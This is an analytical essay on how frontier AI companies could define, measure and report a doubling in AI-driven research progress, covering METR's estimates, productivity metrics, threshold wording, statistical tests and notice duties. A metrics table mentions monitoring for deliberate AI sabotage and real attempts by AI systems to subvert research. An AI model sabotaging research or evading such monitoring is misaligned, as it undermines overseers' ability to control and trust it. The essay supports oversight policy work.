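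The trend in METR's time horizons is steadier than the individual figures. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that the analysis couldn't rule out and that might change the doubling time. Even so, a trigger based on a drop in the doubling time looks safer than one based on a horizon of a particular number of hours.

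A steady doubling time doesn't guarantee a steady rate of progress, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analyzed the difficulty of 228 tasks for 26 AI systems and found that it barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would seem to improve faster while passing through a range like this, even if research had not sped up. The best models passed this range long ago, but there are too few very long tasks to tell whether a similar one exists at longer task lengths.

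METR published an updated test set in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

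At that speed, test tasks have to become about ten times as long every year to stay ahead of the models. Long tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the work of designing them.

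The update also added work that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, and to design new AI evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. The newest models had still improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar". Grades this coarse can show improvement but can hardly show whether its pace has doubled, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

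Benchmarks can also misrepresent a laboratory's own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google measured on real internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that influential forecasts therefore exaggerate what AI can do. For a disclosure rule, it matters more that only the companies can produce the realistic figures.

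### Merged code

A company's software records how much code its staff merge every day, so the count can change months before a better model appears. At Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. An auditor with access to the codebase could check the count in an afternoon. Judging how much research the extra code represents is much harder.

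Kwa, who derived a researcher uplift of 2.8 from the eightfold rise in code output, tested whether the estimate depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding, so they must code more than 20 times as fast to produce eight times as much. If it replaces other work well, they spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 is enough. At an eightfold rise, the differences in speed and time spent coding nearly cancel, so the uplift estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions. Kwa therefore prefers total code output to coding speed as a basis for estimating uplift.

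The estimate is much more sensitive to what the code is worth. In an early METR trial, developers wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, by the central estimate. If Anthropic's code is equally wordy, the real increase is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed model puts the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. AI also makes it easy to write things nobody would have bothered with before, such as a chart of every dependency in a project. Some staff may also enjoy producing code this way. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely and gives 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

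Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought Kwa concluded too much from one metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6. Anthropic could resolve part of this disagreement by having experienced engineers grade a random sample of its old and new code. Without such a sample, the amount of merged code is more useful as a reason to ask questions than as a test of whether the company has crossed a threshold.

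### Asking staff and running trials

Surveys are inexpensive, and companies already run them. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked separately about *speed*, meaning how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and *value*, meaning how much more useful work people produce with it.

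The two can differ a lot. Suppose that someone spends 10% of the week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and gets no help with anything else. That person's speedup for the week is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

even if the website is worth almost nothing. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the medians for three differently worded questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about speed, which would inflate the company's figures.

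Even the value figures may be unreliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards those with strong views. METR's own staff, who knew about earlier research on overestimation, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains.

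METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. It also found that the company had counted one missing answer as negative. The surveys in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer matters. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and asked Anthropic for signals that would appear earlier. It recommends that companies ask about value and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may have a more realistic view than the staff using the tools. Outsiders can check how a company ran its survey but cannot verify the answers.

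Controlled trials don't rely on people's impressions. Researchers randomly choose which tasks a developer may use AI for and compare the results. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI made 16 developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

That method is becoming less reliable because developers don't want to give up AI. METR, quoted in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, says more of them were declining to take part for this reason, which probably made its estimate of the speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR (2026) adds that some participants left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, including one who completed none of those tasks. Others had trouble reporting how long a task took because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A trial needs people who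 will work without AI, and there are fewer of them as AI becomes more useful, so trials are likely to be least reliable when a trigger should apply.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as an alternative. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied this method to transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimated time savings of a factor of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used coding agents. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper bound on real uplift, since people choose tasks that suit the agent. A company could run this analysis continuously on records it already keeps, and an auditor could repeat it.

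### A catalogue of metrics

Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 and rated each for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive the results would be. The last column marks the four they recommend for confidential reporting to governments.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | For governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI performance on research tasks | High | Low | |
| 2. Trials comparing AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
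| 3. Share of deliberate AI sabotage that monitoring catches in tests | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | |
| 4. Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate | |
| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low | |
| 7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High | Yes |
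| 8. How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | |
| 9. Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | |
| 10. Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Yes |
| 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |
| 12. How the company divides its compute | Moderate to high | High | Yes |
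| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Yes |
| 14. What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | |

The *division of compute* is probably the easiest of the four for an outsider to verify, because companies track their computing power closely to control costs, and an auditor can compare a reported figure with bills and job records. If AI is taking over research, a growing share of compute should go to running models inside the company. Comparing this with the compute that serves customers helps separate automation from ordinary growth. The share can also change because customer demand changes or because models need less compute to run. Compute as a share of research spending is simpler still, but it rises whenever chips become more expensive or the company starts a larger training run.

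Tracking *researchers' time* would show automation in more detail. Software could classify what is on a researcher's screen and record a shift from writing code to instructing AI systems and reviewing their output. Staff may object to the surveillance, and the software would miss someone thinking about a problem on a walk. Time use can also change because the company has changed its priorities.

AI's role in *high-stakes decisions* could be the earliest warning. Companies could add a short questionnaire to the approval process for large training runs, asking whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that managers accepted largely unchanged. In spring 2026, Anthropic's models were still weak at choosing what to do next, so progress there might precede a further speedup. But the answers are subjective, staff may play down AI's role to protect their reputations,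 and a bad decision by an AI system would count as much as a good one.

None of the four metrics recommended for governments measures the rate of progress. Chan and colleagues classify only metrics 1, 2, 5, 6 and 11 as bearing on it, and they describe number 5, the efficiency figure, as tracking it directly. If companies need half as much compute this year for the same score, efficiency has doubled. A government that received only the four confidential metrics could see how much a company was automating and whether its AI systems were misbehaving, but it would also need the efficiency figure or a benchmark index to tell whether progress had doubled.

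Automation is also an uneven guide to the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go 10 times as fast, but at 95% it would go 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues warn that automating a final bottleneck might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics. They also warn that most of the data would come from the companies, which might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

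### What "2x" means on different measures

Cotra starts with a doubled rate of progress and estimates that it requires roughly tenfold researcher uplift, which shows how much the choice of measure matters.

Her first assumption is that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. Let *a* be the baseline growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and *c* that of training compute, both in logarithms so that they add up. Doubling overall progress means reaching 2(*a* + *c*), of which compute still supplies *c*. Algorithms must therefore improve faster by a factor of

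(2*a* + *c*) / *a* = 2 + *c*/*a*

For overall progress to double in speed while compute grows at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 3 times as fast if algorithms and compute contributed equally before, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, and 2.5 times as fast if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 is wider because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration to estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms and compute contributed equally before, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup.

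The second assumption is that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, and that AI speeds up only the labour. This gives her range of 4 to 9 times the labour, but the range depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.55, it is about 3.5 to 7.4 times. With an exponent of 0.4, because experiments are more of a bottleneck, it is about 5.7 to 15.6 times.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling already rules out the view that a shortage of compute tightly limits what extra labour can achieve, though the limit could still appear later. He also notes that some of the recent speedup came from progress getting easier, such as through reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. To that extent, Cotra's chain overstates how much AI must be helping researchers.

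Her third assumption is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that research effort has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at their baseline rate, and that AI now makes them improve 2.5 times as fast. At first, this takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the labour. After three months, researchers have made 7.5 months' worth of progress, so they are 4.5 months ahead of schedule and face correspondingly harder problems. To keep up the pace, they need 2^(4.5/12) ≈ 1.3 times the research effort, and since only labour can supply it, 1.3² ≈ 1.7 times the labour. The required uplift has risen from 6.25 to about 10.5.

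The result is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report, but people tend to overstate such gains, and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Her tenfold uplift means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way. Survey questions about how many extra colleagues AI is worth, such as one of METR's, therefore measure something slightly different.

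The table combines Cotra's first two assumptions with Kwa's simplest formula for code to show what each measure would imply when it reached 2. It assumes that algorithms and training compute contributed equally to baseline progress, and it doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Measure that has doubled | Researcher uplift | Speedup in algorithmic progress | Speedup in overall progress |
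|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Researcher uplift | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Overall progress | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A "2x" trigger based on merged code would thus apply when overall progress was only about 10% faster, while one based on overall progress would apply when it was 100% faster. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code by the spring of 2026 would mean that overall progress was about a third faster. METR estimated that progress in October was at about double speed. Some of the difference may come from acceleration over the summer, and some from AI's help with work other than coding, which the formula ignores. A regulator relying on merged code alone would have expected much slower progress than METR estimated.

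### Published figures without limits

Companies have begun to publish some of these metrics. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists what Anthropic and OpenAI had reported by October 2026. Anthropic had published figures on productivity, AI's role in development, its ability to oversee and interrupt AI agents, and the resources those agents use. It reported that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. OpenAI had reported productivity, the pace of experiments, the use of coding agents broken down by researcher and type of task, and how often agents succeed or need human help on tasks of different lengths.

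Bodkin and colleagues would instead base a limit on whether staff can explain their work to an independent auditor without AI's help. If they can't, development of that work would stop until they can. This would give the auditor a definite condition to judge, though it wouldn't measure acceleration. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed a value at which its published metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic's threshold applies to the overall rate of progress, so the share of work that Claude leads could rise from 26% to 60% without obliging the company to do anything.

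## Setting the threshold and deciding whether it has been crossed

Once a developer has chosen a measure, it has to state what value crosses the threshold and how sure anyone must be that the measure has reached it. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic addressed the value in two sentences and two footnotes and said almost nothing about certainty. The threshold nominally covers any field in which fast research could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, the company assesses only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers.

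The threshold is crossed if either AI could replace the company's research staff or progress has doubled in speed for reasons connected with AI.

### Replacing the research staff

To meet the first condition, Anthropic's models must be able to substitute fully for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. An accountant could check the cost by comparing the payroll with the price of the computing power. Deciding whether the models could do all the work takes judgment, because the company is unlikely to test this by having them work without the researchers.

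The condition is also very demanding. If AI could do the jobs of 95 researchers out of 100, the company still wouldn't meet it, although research might by then be going many times faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of METR's assessment, reports that in autumn 2026 AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The doubling condition will therefore probably apply first, and a government that relied on full substitution alone would learn about the acceleration very late.

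### The two baselines for a doubling

To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares this rate with two baselines, both of which exclude significant help from AI: the rate it would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen. Since the pace has to be double both, only the higher baseline matters. If *r* is the current rate, *c* the rate expected without AI and *h* the fastest past rate, the condition is

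*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*)

Suppose *h* is 1 and good ideas are running out, so that without AI the pace would have fallen to 0.5. AI brings it back up to 1. AI has doubled the pace, but only to its old level, so the condition isn't met. Anthropic reworded the policy in July to exclude such cases. A government might still want to know that half of a company's progress now depended on AI. If better training methods would instead have raised the pace to 1.4 without AI, the pace has to reach 2.8 before the condition is met.

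The historical baseline depends on the period chosen. A footnote requires at least three model generations, but the policy doesn't define a generation. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025. During that time, Anthropic released Claude 3, 3.5, 3.7, 4, 4.1 and 4.5, which are six generations if every new number counts and two if only whole numbers do. The average rate over such a period may also be lower than the rate during its fastest stretch. If the fastest three generations improved 20% faster than the average, a pace of 1.9 times the average would be about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

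The speedup estimate could also be too low. Anthropic's staff were already merging far more code by late 2025, so AI had probably begun to help before METR's baseline ended. A baseline without that help would be lower, which would make the estimated speedup larger.

The word "expect" lets the company give a warning before the faster models exist, and Anthropic relied on it for its finding in November. But the policy doesn't say how soon the company must expect the doubling or how confident it must be. Under a literal reading, a company meets the condition whether it expects a doubling next month or in 2030. Recent forecasts have also been poor. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, as Mowshowitz recounts. A rule could require, for instance, at least even odds of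 a doubling within six months. An outsider could then ask to see the forecast and later check how it turned out.

### How much must be due to AI

The second condition also requires that it be "plausible" that the doubling is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that the trend, if it continues, will lead to even greater acceleration. "Plausible" is a lower standard than "likely", the word Anthropic uses one sentence earlier when it introduces the condition. A company that saw one chance in three that AI was the main cause could fairly call this plausible but not likely.

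The baselines seem to make the requirement of a plausible link to AI redundant. If progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, then AI has caused the doubling. Anthropic may have meant the expected rate more loosely, as a projection of the old trend. The condition would then require a doubling relative to that trend and a plausible link to AI. On the strict reading, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and show that actual progress is twice as fast.

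The table separates what someone could measure from what someone would have to judge.

| Wording or condition | Measurable | A matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "fully substitute" for research staff | Cost of the models compared with the payroll | Whether the models could do all the work |
| "observe or expect" | Scores of existing models | How far ahead to look and how confident to be |
| "aggregate capabilities" | Scores on a chosen index | Which index represents capabilities as a whole |
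| Double the rate | The ratio of two slopes | How certain the ratio must be |
| The rate expected without AI | Nothing directly | The whole figure |
| The fastest extended rate without AI | Slopes for past models | What a generation is and when AI's help became significant |
| "substantially attributable" to automation | Growth in staff and compute | AI's share and how large it must be |
| Even greater acceleration to come | Nothing yet | Whether bottlenecks will prevent it |

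From October 2024, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so uncertainty counted against the company. Under the 2026 wording, the threshold is met only if the company determines that it is, so uncertainty about the pace of progress can now count against a crossing. Uncertainty about AI's share of the speedup still counts towards one, because a plausible link is enough. The company concedes in the policy's list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding consequences, might be sensible.

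### The thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI chose a much larger speedup in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which it set out to rewrite in 2026. A model reached Critical, the highest level for self-improvement, if it could work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it could produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation was the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed. A model reached High, a lower level, if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

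OpenAI's version was easier to apply in one respect, because it used 2024 as a fixed baseline and nobody had to estimate what the pace would have been without AI. It also guarded against flukes by requiring the speedup to last for several months, but at five times the 2024 pace, a three-month wait allows 15 months of baseline progress. Anthropic's policy has a duration requirement for the baseline but doesn't say how long the doubled pace must last.

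The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reached the acceleration level if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The February 2025 version had given the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate, but the company later dropped the number. A model reached the automation level if it could do all the work of any one team at Google that was trying to improve AI, at roughly comparable cost. This is a lower bar than replacing everyone, since a model could meet it by doing the work of one small team whose tasks happened to suit AI.

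Under these texts, a company whose rate of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's condition but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Whether it would meet Google DeepMind's condition depends on what "substantially" means. If a government asked all three companies to report when they crossed their own thresholds, it could not compare the answers.

### METR's estimate

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data, including figures on headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model usage, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on existing records for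 their scores. Brinsa explains that for models Anthropic never released, the timeline uses the day when most employees got access.

The main analysis used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year brings almost as much progress as two years did at the baseline pace.

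The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing the assumed distribution produced the wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Its overall judgment that the pace had roughly doubled also drew on other evidence, and even then, according to Brinsa, the team was not unanimous.

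METR suggested two reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.4 is presumably closer to the truth. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. A rule that specified one version of the index in advance would have prevented an argument over which to use, but it might have specified the wrong one.

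The estimate is also narrower than the policy's wording, because it concerns well-specified tasks and METR was unsure how far the results extend to capabilities in general. Anthropic's best models are also close to the top score on more and more benchmarks, so those benchmarks measure less of any further improvement.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further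 over the next year. This finding is relevant to the policy's requirement that the trend look likely to continue.

An 80% share easily satisfies a requirement that AI's role be plausible. On the strict reading of the baselines, however, the threshold is still some way off. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old one. If a fifth of that increase, or 0.18, has other causes, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the actual pace is only 1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6 times as fast. With AI's share still at 80%, the pace is double what it would have been without AI when

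*r* = 2 × [1 + 0.2 × (*r* − 1)]

which gives *r* ≈ 2.7. In the body of the post in which she concludes that Anthropic has crossed, Cotra summarises the condition using only the historical baseline. Her conclusion is reasonable on the loose reading and hard to defend on the strict one.

### Other explanations of the trend

A real speedup may not be the kind that the threshold is meant to catch. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous blogger's thread that continued after METR's report came out, notes that the scores of the best models on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nearly all of this speedup came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of increase also roughly doubled.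 They then rose along a roughly straight line, as OpenAI's had.

nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain two such similar changes differently. Nobody thought coding agents had caused the first, because they weren't good enough at the time. The second could be the same improvement in training, arriving a year later at a different company. In that case, most of the new pace belongs in the baseline, since Anthropic would have reached it without AI's help, and the speedup due to AI might be small.

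METR had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, and it too thought that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking how it got from there to 80% a year later. The public trend can't settle the matter yet either. A new training method should raise the pace once, while AI that helps build better AI should keep raising it. Another year of scores might show which has happened, but a rule that required them would delay notice by a year.

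There might also have been a sudden jump in scores followed by a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of an AI model. dprkay accepts METR's argument against a jump alone, but finds that a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well.

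The policy defines doubling as making two baseline years' progress in one year, so a one-time jump can count toward it. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 index points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15, so two baseline years are worth about 30 points. At 1.63 times the old slope, the company would gain about 24.5 points in a year, and a single jump of 5.5 points would make up the difference. It would then have met the threshold without doubling its underlying pace, and it would fall back below the threshold the next year unless there was another jump.

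A rule can specify in advance which shapes of trend the analyst must compare. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* sets out seven candidates, including a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, a line with one break, and several curves that steepen smoothly. The paper uses a standard criterion that penalises extra complexity to decide whether the data justify the break. The penalty is needed because an analyst who is free to put the break anywhere can nearly always find a place where it improves the fit.

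The choice of shape also affects the estimate of the current pace. If the pace averaged 1.9 over the year since October 2025, it may have jumped to 1.9 at once and stayed there, or climbed steadily from 1 to 2.8. In the second case, it passed 2 in the spring of 2026, months before the average would. A threshold for the "rate of progress" should therefore state the period over which the rate is measured. Otherwise, two analysts who agree on every score could still disagree by half a year about when the company crossed it.

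### Four tests for the same number

Even with the index, baseline and period settled, someone must decide how to handle uncertainty. At least four tests could be used to decide whether a pace has reached 2.0, and they give conflicting results for METR's main estimate. The last column shows how high the estimate would have to be to count as a crossing under each test, if the relative uncertainty stayed the same.

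| Test | Crossed when | Result for 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | The best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed | 2.0 |
| Lower bound | The whole interval is at or above 2 | Not crossed | 2.5 |
| Upper bound | The interval reaches 2 | Crossed | 1.4 |
| Stated probability of 25% | The chance that the pace is at least 2 is 25% or more | Crossed | 1.8 |

So a threshold of 2 could take effect at any estimate from 1.4 to 2.5. With the upper-bound test, even the lower estimate METR got by including all developers would be just high enough, if it was equally precise.

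The fourth test requires a probability, and a rough one is easy to calculate. Assume that the logarithm of the true pace follows a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of 1.9. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

(ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / 3.92 ≈ 0.16

The threshold of 2 is (ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.16 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is about 37%. A confidence interval doesn't show how likely each value is, so the 37% figure is only a convenient approximation.

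The probability also depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of METR's interval is 2.05 rather than 1.9, and centring the distribution there raises the probability to about 56%. But an analyst who thought the all-developer figure of 1.4 was equally likely to be the right centre would lower it to about 19%. The strict reading of the baselines lowers it further, to only a few per cent, because the pace then has to exceed 2.7. A rule that depends on a probability should therefore require the holder to publish the method along with the number, or at least to show both to a reviewer.

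The tests help explain how Anthropic and METR could reach different conclusions about the mid-July models from similar evidence. According to Brinsa, Anthropic privately estimated the speedup at just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic was in effect using a point-estimate test when it said publicly that the speedup was still below two. METR's view that the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold is closer to an upper-bound test. The September documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the speedup as at least 1.5, as Mowshowitz notes, and a reader could easily mistake that minimum for a best estimate.

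Which test is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real crossing. If *p* is the probability that the company has crossed, it should give notice when the expected cost of silence is higher than that of speaking:

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be for a confidential notice, the cutoff is 25%, and a 37% chance of a crossing is enough to disclose. If a false alarm is twice as bad as a miss, as it could be for a public announcement, the cutoff is 67%, and the company should wait. The lower-bound test corresponds to a cutoff of 97.5%, which makes sense only if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a miss. It also perversely delays disclosure by companies that measure their progress badly, because their intervals are wider.

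### Repeated checks and the cost of waiting

A developer that checks regularly has many opportunities to be wrong. Suppose it checks every quarter for three years, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% would require a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4% per check, and a test that strict would miss many real crossings.

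In practice the checks would not be independent, because one quarter contains too little data. If models arrive at a steady rate, the uncertainty in a slope falls with the length of the period to the power 1.5, so an estimate from three months is about eight times as uncertain as one from a year. Even with a year of data, METR's estimate had an interval more than one unit wide. Each quarterly check would therefore need to reuse most of the data from the previous check, so mistakes would tend to recur. Three years contain only three year-long periods that don't overlap, so the chance of at least one false alarm in that time would be between 14% and 46%.

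A common remedy is a *persistence requirement*, which means the measure must stay above the threshold for a stated time. Requiring two independent checks in a row to find a crossing reduces the chance of a false alarm over the three years from 46% to less than 3%. The protection is weaker if the checks use overlapping data, because the same unusual model can raise both results.

A persistence requirement, such as two detections in a row, delays disclosure. If the pace of progress has doubled, waiting one more quarter allows as much progress as six months at the baseline pace. The delay can be much longer than a quarter unless the test rarely misses a real doubling. If each quarterly check has only a 50% chance of detecting it, the first detection takes two quarters on average, while two in a row take six. The four extra quarters allow as much progress as two years at the baseline pace.

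A better way to use a series of uncertain readings is to add them up. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed this in 1954 for inspecting factory output, and the method is now known as the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM. Each quarter, the analyst takes the new reading *x*, subtracts a reference value *k*, and adds the result to a running total that may never fall below zero:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

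The analyst raises the alarm when *S* reaches a chosen limit. A natural *k* for detecting a rise in pace from 1 to 2 is the midpoint, 1.5. Readings near 1 then pull *S* back toward zero, and readings near 2 build it up. The example below uses invented readings and a limit of 1 for *S*.

| Quarter | Measured pace | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
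| 5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

CUSUM raises the alarm in the fifth quarter. A rule requiring two consecutive readings of at least 2 would still not have been triggered by the sixth, although four readings in a row had been close to 2 or above it. The CUSUM total also recovers from a single fluke. If one reading of 2.4 comes between readings of 1.0, the total rises to 0.9, falls to 0.4 and then returns to zero.

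Using CUSUM still requires judgment about the threshold. With these settings, a steady pace of 1.7 would also set off the alarm after five quarters, so the method can detect a lasting rise above 1.5 but can't confirm that the pace has reached 2. Raising the limit reduces false alarms, but each 0.5 added to it delays detection by about one quarter when the true pace is 2. CUSUM also needs fairly precise readings, and quarterly slopes from a benchmark index are too uncertain. It would work better with a measure that a company records continuously, such as the compute needed to reach a given score.

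The interval between checks could also depend on progress rather than the calendar. Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency), or after three months' worth of improvements made after a model's main training. The company then extended the three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the policy's worked example, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. At double that pace, it takes less than four. Checks tied to effective compute therefore become more frequent when research speeds up. Anthropic's regular risk reports follow a calendar schedule.

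## Attaching a duty to notify

A company can find that its pace of progress has doubled and still tell nobody. Because the holder decides whatever a rule leaves out, a disclosure rule has to specify who receives the notice, what it must contain, what event starts the notice period, how long that period lasts, and what happens if no notice arrives.

### The elements of a notice duty

A rule that names only "the government" as the recipient lets the holder send the notice to any office, even one where nobody can judge its contents. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. Without that funding and power, a notice could sit for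 weeks before it reached anyone able to act on it.

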